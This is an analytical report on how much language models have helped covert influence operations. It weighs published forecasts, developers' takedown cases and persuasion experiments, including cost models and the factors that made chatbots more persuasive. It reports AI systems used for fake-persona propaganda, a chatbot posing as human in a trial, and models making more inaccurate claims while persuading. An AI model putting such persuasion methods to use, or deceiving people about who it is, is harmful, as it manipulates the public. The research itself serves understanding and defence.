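# How much language models have helped influence operations: forecasts compared with disrupted campaigns

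## What an influence operation is and what uplift would mean

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and exile movements run them, as do marketing firms that sell them as a service. Since 2019, researchers and AI developers have forecast that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, would make these operations cheaper, larger and more persuasive. Since 2024, developers have also published accounts of operators they caught using their products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used the company's model, Claude, to fill about 70 fake news sites. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the material Anthropic found drew little observable engagement from real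 audiences.

To judge how much AI helped in that case, we need to compare the result with what the agency would have managed without Claude. Without that comparison, the case can be read either way. The agency filled 70 news sites without hiring journalists, which looks like a large gain, but hardly anybody reacted, which looks like no gain at all.

### Persuasion with a hidden sponsor

Influence operations differ from ordinary persuasion more by hiding their sponsor than by saying false things. A minister who uses an official account to take credit for a decision on electricity prices is doing publicity. But when a Claude user produced praise for a Kenyan minister in batches of 50 posts, written to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary people, that was an influence operation, whether or not any of the posts were untrue. Ben Nimmo, who has investigated covert operations for a decade,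 made the same point in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca. He said that most of what such operations have posted over the years was opinion that broke no platform's rules, and that the problem was the fake accounts and the coordination.

Definitions of an influence operation differ on whether the people responsible must hide their role. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) defines the term as attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes without revealing the identity or intentions of the people responsible. Anthropic writes only that operators "typically" conceal themselves, and its 2026 cases include people producing material for the Russian state media outlets RT and Sputnik. The broader definition matters when counting audiences, because a state broadcaster already has an audience before anyone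 uses a language model.

### From a plan to a changed mind

An influence operation has to complete several stages before it can have any effect, and a language model can help with one stage without helping with the next.

An influence operation starts with planning. The operator picks a target and a message, acquires accounts, web domains or an office, and invents identities to match. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) draws on cases that Meta's investigators handle and splits online operations into ten phases, the first six of which concern preparation and staying hidden. Some operators use language models even at this stage. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts for a radio station and scoring sheets for ranking its staff.

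Operators then have to produce the content: articles, comments, translations and biographies for fake personas. Nimmo and Hutchins's list, which also has to fit hacking and fraud, has no separate phase for writing, but writing is where a language model most obviously helps. OpenAI assessed that all five operators in its 2024 report generated more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone.

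Operators then have to distribute their material. Some "post and pray", in Nimmo and Hutchins's phrase, which means they put it online without trying to reach anyone in particular. Others buy advertisements, choose hashtags their audience follows, or submit articles to genuine news outlets. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that ran from 2014 to 2019, once placed a blog about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service. Nimmo told the Canadian committee that no real person appears to have seen any of the operation's hundreds of posts. Secondary Infektion failed to find an audience before chatbots were available, which is relevant when judging AI-assisted campaigns that also fail to find one.

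Whether real people see the material depends heavily on who posts it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, who generated seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 on an account with 827. This was not a controlled experiment, and the tweets' wording differed, but the model and the prompt were the same for all six, so neither can explain the gap. OpenAI thought follower counts were the more likely cause.

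Views and engagement, meaning visible reactions such as likes, replies and shares, may also come from the operation itself. The builders of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia used Claude to write dashboards for about a thousand fake accounts, and Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Other operators have generated replies to their own posts.

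The last stage is a change in what people think or do, and there is very little evidence on it. To show such a change, a researcher would need to know what readers believed before they saw the material and how views changed over the same weeks among similar people who never saw it. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, called the impact of influence operations difficult to evaluate precisely. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compared six frameworks for assessing impact and found the psychological side still underdeveloped in all of them. EU DisinfoLab separates "effective" impact, meaning actions or attitude changes offline, from "potential" impact, which analysts infer from traces such as views and spread across platforms. Establishing effective impact often requires research on human subjects.

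Takedown reports, which developers and platforms publish about operators they have banned, almost never include research of that kind. In its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), OpenAI judged that a Chinese campaign against American data centres mattered for reasons other than any shift in public opinion, and said it had found no meaningful breakout beyond the operation's own activity. It is reasonable to infer from the lack of breakout that the campaign changed few minds, because posts cannot persuade people who never see them, but the evidence is about reach, not opinion.

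### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the difference AI makes to an operation, compared with what the same operator would have done without it. If Y stands for whatever one wants to measure, then

uplift = Y(with AI) − Y(without AI)

for one operator over one period. An investigator can at best observe the first term. The second belongs to a history that did not happen, and somebody has to estimate it.

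The answer also depends on what Y is. Suppose a hypothetical operator has ten writers who produce 100 articles a week for 2,000 readers. With a model, the same writers produce 1,000 articles a week, but the number of readers stays the same. The operator's efficiency, meaning its output for a given amount of labour, money and time, has increased tenfold. Its reach, meaning how many real people, communities and news outlets the material gets to, has not changed. If the operator instead dismisses nine of the writers and still produces 100 articles a week, output per writer also rises tenfold, but nobody outside the operation would notice a difference. In both cases, we still don't know whether any of the readers changed their minds.

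Efficiency can turn into reach. An operator who saves money on writers might spend it on advertising, or might make so many attempts that one of them spreads widely. Savings alone don't show that this happens, so it has to be checked against actual campaigns.

A fair estimate of uplift compares the model with the ways an operation could produce content without AI, and most of the difficulty lies in setting that baseline. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, copied articles from authentic sites for its PeaceData website in 2020, recruited freelance writers who did not know whom they were working for, and found a professional translator.

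An operation carried out without one model may still have used another. In October 2025 a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead anyway. The user's other reports mentioned hundreds of staff and Chinese models running on local machines. ChatGPT did not help plan the campaign, but AI may still have helped carry it out.

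Uplift can be negative. OpenAI found operators who had pasted its models' refusal messages onto their websites and social media accounts, which makes it harder to pass as concerned citizens.

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), leading AI organisations define "uplift" in contradictory ways. RAND, a policy research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, has meant gains from one model version to the next. Anthropic describes uplift both as a boost in capability and as the additional harm done with AI, but the first doesn't always lead to the second. A firm may become able to publish thousands of articles and do very little harm with them, and the French agency may well be an example.

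The cleanest estimate of uplift comes from a controlled trial in which one group has access to the model and another does not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites this as the standard meaning of an "uplift study". Researchers can run such a trial on volunteers, but no intelligence service will let them run one on its officers. For real campaigns, they have to compare an operation before and after it adopted AI, or compare similar operations with and without it. These comparisons are weaker evidence because budgets, staff, platform rules and the news all change at the same time. This report therefore uses "predicted uplift" for the gain that forecasts, cost models, experiments or tests of a model lead one to expect, and "realized uplift" for the gain that actual campaigns obtained, so far as the evidence shows it.

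### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate the campaigns they disrupt on a six-category scale that Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. He wanted a measure that investigators could apply as soon as they found an operation, using evidence that others could check. According to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020), the scale does this without requiring anyone to measure changes in the targets' behaviour. Nimmo also worried that operators exaggerate. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency boasted that it had already interfered in the vote, but it had actually run about 100 Instagram accounts, which were already gone.

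| Category | How far the material has spread | What an investigator has to find |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Posts on a single platform, and no sign that another group took them up |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | The same material on further platforms, or pick-up by a second community |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Both kinds of spread together |
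| Four | Out of social media and into mainstream media | An article or broadcast that carries the material |
| Five | Amplification by high-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates | A statement or post in which such a person repeats it |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | A decision or event that the operation triggered, or the call itself |

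Anthropic put the Kenyan posts in Category One because they stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on a single platform. It put the French and Malaysian networks in Category Two because they were active in several places, but with no evidence of a following beyond their own accounts.

The categories are based on where material spread, not on how many people saw it. OpenAI placed the Rybar-linked operation at the top of Category Three, although Rybar's main Telegram channel alone has some 1.4 million subscribers. It placed another operation, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, higher, at the low end of Category Four. That operation may well have had a smaller audience. Its Facebook pages had a few hundred followers and its posts had single-digit reactions, but regional news outlets had published some of its articles.

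More importantly, a rating describes the spread of the whole operation, not AI's contribution to it, so it does not measure uplift. The radio station in the Central African Republic received a Four because it broadcast the operator's material every day on FM. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded that station in 2017, years before Claude existed. Claude may have saved the station's staff a great deal of work, but it did not give the station its ability to broadcast.

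OpenAI gave an even higher rating in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It rated Dark Clark, its name for a Russian operation that ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, Category Five. This was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most instances, however, OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign material. They mostly used ChatGPT to write up their work for their superiors, as NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also reported. The Category Five rating is therefore not a measure of what AI-generated propaganda achieved.

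An operation rated Category Two may still have become much more efficient, because the scale does not measure what an operation cost. The scale also suits campaigns that seek a wide audience better than those that work through private relationships, a gap that *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes to fill.

It remains unclear how much language models added to the efficiency and reach of the campaigns that developers have caught. It is also unclear whether we could have predicted this from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do under controlled conditions. A test can show that a model writes fluent political articles in 20 languages. The French agency had access to that ability but lacked readers.

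## What was forecast: cheaper, larger and more persuasive campaigns

Most forecasts about language models and influence operations are about writing, which the French agency had no trouble doing. Forecasters paid much less attention to how an operator finds readers. They also tended to describe what a model "could" do without giving a date or a quantity, so we have to turn the forecasts into testable claims before comparing them with actual campaigns.

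### The warnings about GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, and declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and produce spam and faked or abusive social media posts. OpenAI inferred that technology was making disinformation campaigns cheaper from the quality of GPT-2's writing and from earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, not from a study of what campaigns spend. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage about half the time, and it sometimes made factual errors such as describing fires burning under water.

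OpenAI then released progressively larger versions over nine months to give people time to assess each one. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that malicious use of the second-largest version could change the plan to release the largest. The company released the largest in November 2019. People in a Cornell University survey had rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release it. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but predicted that misuse would become more likely as models wrote more reliably and coherently. Nine months without strong evidence of misuse were weak evidence either way, because anyone could run the released versions out of OpenAI's sight, and the company admitted that it could not know of every threat.

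GPT-3 followed in 2020. Ben Buchanan and three colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. Their report, *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (May 2021), found that GPT-3 excelled at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and did reasonably well at rewriting news articles to fit a worldview. For persuasive messages, the researchers had a person select the best results. They concluded that GPT-3 would not replace everyone in an operation, but would help people produce messages of moderate to high quality on a much greater scale than before. They called this a low-end estimate, because a government would have more resources and fewer scruples, and described an internet flooded with automated propaganda as plausible but not inevitable. Axios' *The disinformation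 threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes their view that no existing autonomous system could replace the entire Internet Research Agency.

The CSET researchers also suggested how volume might turn into reach. In a passage that the news outlet Vice quotes, they wrote that spreading many narratives perhaps increases the odds that one goes viral. If each post has the same small chance q of spreading widely, and posts succeed or fail independently, then the chance that at least one of n posts spreads is

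1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose each post has a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a hit. An operator who publishes 1,000 posts has a 1% chance of at least one hit, and one who publishes 100,000 has a 63% chance. But if nobody follows the accounts, the chance per post may be close to zero, and even a hundredfold increase in posts won't help much. The chance per post may also fall as operators publish more, because readers have limited attention. So the argument works best for an operator who already has some way of getting noticed.

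### Actors, behaviour and content

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) contains the fullest set of predictions. Its six authors, from CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, had held a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. Two of them, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova, had also written the 2021 CSET report with Buchanan, so the agreement between the two works is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

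They expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists of more kinds and to give an advantage to influence-for-hire firms, which run operations for paying clients. They had some evidence that people with few resources could already use language models for such work. One researcher adapted a public model to 4chan, an anonymous message board, and posted more than 30,000 of its messages there. A Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Medicaid in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. Other researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students, and on some topics the legislators answered both at the same rate.

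These examples show that text had become cheap to produce, but in all three cases it also cost almost nothing to distribute. A message board shows posts to whoever is visiting, and consultations and legislators' offices exist partly to receive comments from strangers. By contrast, a new account on X or Facebook starts with no followers.

As for behaviour, Goldstein and colleagues predicted that campaigns would grow once operators could automate the writing. They also predicted that existing tactics would become cheaper, such as testing messages on one platform before spreading the successful ones to others. They expected new tactics too, such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time and articles written separately for each combination of reader characteristics. The value of tailoring depends on how much more persuasive a tailored article is than a few general ones, which they regarded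 as uncertain.

On content, they predicted that messages would become more persuasive, especially from operators who don't know the language or culture of their targets, and that operations would become harder to discover. Investigators had often found fake accounts because the accounts posted identical text, and a model can word every post differently. Takedown reports are a poor way to check the prediction about discovery, because they cover only discovered operations.

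Goldstein and colleagues said they were highly confident only that language models would be useful for influence operations. They wrote that their projections of the technology's development were not "explicit forecasts". One unknown was when easy-to-use tools would become public, which they thought would bring in propagandists who knew nothing about machine learning. They listed no free online tool for producing state-of-the-art text at scale as of 2022. ChatGPT came out a few weeks before they published, so that condition has been met and we can check their other expectations.

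### Musser's estimate of the savings

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) quantified the claim about cost. It starts with an operation in which people write everything. If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w/L dollars.

Figures for hourly wages (w) and posts written per hour (L) are hard to find, and nearly all of Musser's come from Russia. Job advertisements for the Internet Research Agency and an offer a reporter received from Cyber Front Z, an apparently related organisation, gave wages between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour. The agency's early Twitter staff had to write at least 5 posts an hour, and commenters at Cyber Front Z had to write up to 25. Averaged over these ranges, a human-written post costs $0.44.

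In the version with a language model, a worker prompts the model, reads each output, and approves or rejects it. The worker gets through α times as many posts an hour as someone writing from scratch. Musser let α vary between 2 and 10, on the basis of studies of programmers who used AI to complete code, and it is the shakiest number in the calculation. Running the model costs an amount IC per output, between $0.0006 and $0.024. Only a share p of the outputs is usable, counting those that need a light edit, and the operator pays for the rejects too. Therefore

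cost per usable post = (w / (αL) + IC) / p

The model saves money when this is less than w/L. Since IC is small compared with wages, the condition is roughly α > 1/p. If one output in five is usable, a worker has to review posts more than five times as fast as they could write them.

With the midpoints of Musser's ranges, w is $5.47, L is 15, α is 6 and IC is about $0.01. A human-written post then costs 5.47/15, or about $0.365. Producing and reviewing one output costs 5.47/(15 × 6) + 0.01, or about $0.071. If 75% of outputs are usable (p = 0.75), a usable post costs 0.071/0.75, or about $0.094, which is 74% less than a human-written one. The results for other values of p are as follows.

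| Share of outputs usable | Cost per usable post | Change from human writing | Saving over 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.71 | 94% dearer | −$3.4 million |
| 19% | $0.37 | About the same | About zero |
| 25% | $0.28 | 22% cheaper | $0.8 million |
| 50% | $0.14 | 61% cheaper | $2.2 million |
| 75% | $0.09 | 74% cheaper | $2.7 million |
| 100% | $0.07 | 81% cheaper | $2.9 million |

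Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from the ranges rather than relying on midpoints. On average, the model broke even when 25% of its outputs were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. When 75% were usable, the average saving over ten million posts was $3 million, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimated that a highly reliable model could cut the cost of content by up to 70%.

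Most of the saving comes from early improvements in the share of posts that are usable. In the worked example, going from 25% to 75% usable saves an extra $1.9 million, while going from 75% to 100% saves only about $0.2 million more. By then nearly all the remaining cost is the reviewer's wages. If models in 2023 were already producing usable posts most of the time, later models could save little more by writing better. To save much more, they would have to make the reviewer unnecessary, which would bring the cost down to about a cent.

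The sums are also modest for a government. Ten million posts is a very large campaign, and Musser found only three countries with more in the data that Twitter released for late 2018 to 2021. In the worked example, people could write all ten million for $3.6 million. Musser cites an estimate that states paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020. The saving may matter more to a small firm, for which a few writers' salaries determine whether a contract is profitable. This fits the prediction about new entrants better than the idea that cheap text would greatly expand what a superpower can do.

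Musser also asked what developers could achieve by banning operators. He assumed that each ban would take up half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. An operator who finds this too troublesome can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can run without its developer seeing how they use it. If both models produce usable text more than half the time and the open one is 90% as good, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

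The calculation covers only the cost of content. Musser assumes an operator who already has accounts and channels, and notes that maintaining a large network of accounts is often more expensive than writing for it. If writing made up a fifth of a hypothetical operator's budget, a 74% saving on writing would cut the total by about 15%. The formula does not include readers, so it can be used to estimate gains in efficiency but not in reach. An operator could spend the savings on distribution, but Musser does not estimate the effect of doing so.

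Musser also leaves out improvements in writing quality, which would make the benefit larger than the formula implies. But operators may not try to minimise costs, which would make it smaller. A department whose status depends on its number of staff has little reason to replace them. Deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos) remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, and Musser suspects that ease of use matters more to propagandists than capability. *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, CSET's summary of the work, also says it is not obvious that all propagandists have strong economic reasons to use models at scale.

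### The argument that supply was not the constraint

Musser left distribution out of the calculation, but Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) thought it was the main issue. In *Misinformation reloaded*, they argued that fears about generative AI were overblown because a shortage of misinformation had never limited its consumption. More supply increases consumption only if people want misinformation that they can't find. But false stories were already plentiful, cheap to make and free to read, and most people consumed very little of them. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumed most of them.

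Simon and colleagues made a similar argument about quality. Better propaganda makes no difference to people who never see it, and most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, which can also use AI. Because reliable content is so much more common, they calculated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance. On personalisation, they pointed out that using a model to write a message for a particular voter does not help deliver it, so reaching people remained the bottleneck. They added that research on targeted political advertising had mostly found small effects.

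This is a good argument against expecting ten times as many articles to attract ten times as many readers. It is weaker against influence operations as a whole, because some don't depend on demand for false stories. An operator who fills a politician's replies with ordinary-sounding opinions may be trying to make a view look popular or to crowd out a conversation, and volume might help with either. But people still have to see the replies, so the point about reaching an audience still applies.

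Simon and colleagues acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive media, and that the effects might be larger elsewhere. They set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots would form relationships with large numbers of people and then feed them misinformation. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) later wrote that the outsized effects predicted for the 2024 elections had not happened.

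### Swarms of autonomous personas

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect fleets of AI-controlled personas that win their own followers, a possibility that the critics set aside. One operator might direct thousands of them. The personas would map a social network, join the communities that mattered, talk like their members, and stay for months. They could test many versions of a message, keep what worked, and agree with each other in public until a view seemed widely held.

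Schroeder and colleagues use the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation as their baseline. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as an example of the limits on cost, pace and experimentation in operations that people run by hand. That reading is questionable, because faster writing alone would not have spread the posts to a wider audience. But the swarm forecast also assumes that agents can earn an audience by taking part in communities. If they can, AI would ease the distribution bottleneck, which earlier models did not.

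The definition of a swarm has five parts. The agents must keep persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt in real time to people's responses, work with minimal human oversight, and be able to operate across platforms. A thousand accounts posting AI-written text on a schedule set by an employee would not qualify. An investigator might be able to identify stable identities, coordination and activity on several platforms from posts alone, but would probably need the operator's software or internal records, or a model developer's logs, to establish how much the agents adapt or how little people supervise them.

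Finding a swarm would confirm that operators can build one. Confirming the threat to democracy would also take evidence that real people joined in, and that the swarm reached or persuaded more of them than a comparable operation with human staff. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms they describe depend on how platforms are designed and governed. They give no date more specific than "the next few years", and they expect swarms to evade detectors. Failing to find one would therefore be only weak evidence against their forecast, and weaker still where few investigators are looking. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) have since examined the risks for Africa in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, whereas most of the critics' evidence came from rich democracies.

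### Six claims to check

The forecasts amount to six claims about what operators would gain from language models. The wording here is more definite than in the originals, which mostly use "could" or "may".

1. Volume: operators who adopt language models will publish much more than they did before. Counts of the same operation's output before and after adoption would test this. The further suggestion that volume increases reach needs evidence of more real readers.
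2. Cost: operators will pay much less for each usable post, perhaps two-thirds less with a reliable model. Checking this requires wages, staff numbers and output from inside an operation, and its total budget if the saving is to mean much.
3. New entrants: more groups, and more kinds of groups, will run influence operations, and influence-for-hire firms will gain business. A longer list of banned operators is not enough, because it may only mean that developers have started looking.
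4. Persuasiveness: AI-written messages will change more minds than the messages the same operators would have written themselves. Experiments can test the messages, but a campaign also has to get them read.
5. Tailoring: operators will fit messages to small groups or single people, including in live conversation, and this will work better than one general message. They might well do the first without achieving the second.
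6. Autonomy: fleets of AI personas will run campaigns with minimal human oversight, adapt to the people they meet, and build real audiences that comparable human-run operations would not have reached.

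## Experiments on how persuasive AI-written messages are

Researchers can test two of the six claims, on persuasiveness and on tailoring, without having to find an influence operation. They randomly assign some people to read a message or talk to a chatbot, then compare their opinions with those of people who did neither. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the message or chatbot caused it.

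Researchers report persuasion in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some report the share of people who agree with a statement, so an effect of 10 points means that 10 more people in every 100 agree. Others ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and report the change in the average, so an effect of 10 points means that the average rating rose by 10, though people may not have changed sides.

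### Real propaganda against GPT-3

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared AI-written propaganda with propaganda from real campaigns, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. They used six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Russia or Iran. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three versions.

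In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read about two of six topics and said how much they agreed with the main point of all six. Among people who had read nothing about a topic, 24.4% agreed with its main point, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 version.

A little human help made GPT-3's articles about as persuasive as the original articles. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles never made the intended point, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%. When a fluent English speaker edited the prompts, agreement was 46.4%. Neither figure differed reliably from the result for the original articles. With edited prompts and only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. A real operator would probably do less well than that, because the researchers knew from their own survey which articles had worked best,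 and choosing articles by their results also favors those that scored well by chance.

Reading a GPT-3 article raised agreement by 19 points, but reading the operators' own articles raised it by 23, so an operator who switched to unedited GPT-3 would have saved labour but become slightly less persuasive. (The survey in *Generative propaganda* makes a similar comparison between articles that a state-backed website published before and after it adopted AI.) The operators' articles were also a low standard to match, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. Goldstein and colleagues asked for people's views soon after they had read an article, on subjects that many Americans may never have thought about, such as Syrian oil, so some people may only have repeated what they had just read.

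The evidence suggests that models several generations newer than GPT-3 don't write much better propaganda, at least in single messages. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten American political issues, and tested them on 25,982 people. The leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, so making a model larger adds little once it can do both.

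Single messages do affect readers. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which AI-written messages shifted attitudes, even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons. A review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), cites a large study in which one message moved policy attitudes by about 6 percentage points. An operator who only wants posts and articles still has little reason to pay for the newest model.

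### Conversations with chatbots

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether this helps. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected 76,977 responses from British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The average conversation had seven turns and lasted nine minutes.

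Some participants read a 200-word message from the same model instead of talking to it. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points (41%) further than its messages did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points (52%) further. These figures imply that the messages moved opinions about 7 points and the conversations about 10. In a follow-up a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

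The researchers also varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. Much of the variation was in post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.

| Change | Points added on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
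| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| The same method, with leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training the model to imitate 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.3, not reliably above zero |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

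The reply-picking method raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, but an operator would also need data on which conversations had persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their picker on more than 56,000 conversations.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more checkable claims per conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims often became less accurate, however. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since a Llama model told to invent information made more of them but was no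 more persuasive.

In these experiments, tailoring messages to a person's age, politics and stated reasons added less than half a point, but replying to what the person said seems to have added about three. In two studies of controversial American issues, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British experiments were much larger and so better able to detect a three-point difference, but the 2025 findings make the value of conversation less certain.

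Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during election campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 American presidential election, chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters towards Kamala Harris by almost four points on a 100-point scale, according to the AFP report in The Star's *Studies* (2025). Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that chatbots arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters by a little over two points, and that the shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten. About a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

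Four points is a large effect for an American presidential race. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which campaign advertisements moved candidates' ratings by 0.049 on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points out of 100. The two studies had different participants and settings, so researchers would have to test both on the same people to know whether a chatbot is more persuasive than an advertisement.

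### Newer models against advertisements and experts

In the first experiments to compare chatbots with videos and advertisements, the chatbots were no more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, recruited 5,198 Americans and tried to persuade them that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points around a month later. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

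In one version of the first experiment, Claude introduced itself as a human, but this did not change how persuasive it was. A false identity might still help an operator start a conversation.

Later in 2025, chatbots were more persuasive than the video and the advertisement they were compared with. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On college fees, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. On the minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the advertisement, which came from the earlier study. In a second round, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8.

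Better models may be only part of the reason. The chatbots in the earlier study were told to listen and build rapport, and they wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation. The newer ones had different instructions and wrote 614 words in the first round and 757 in the second. Chen and colleagues also did not confirm that telling a model to use facts generally makes it more persuasive. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

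The most demanding comparison with humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or to one of several leading models. The AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online. The debaters included four world champions, had eight hours of paid preparation, and could win £1,000.

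The researchers then gave the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. This brought them to 9.7 points. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace, about 51 words a message with a wait of about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. So the AI's lead seems to come largely from how much it can write while the other person waits.

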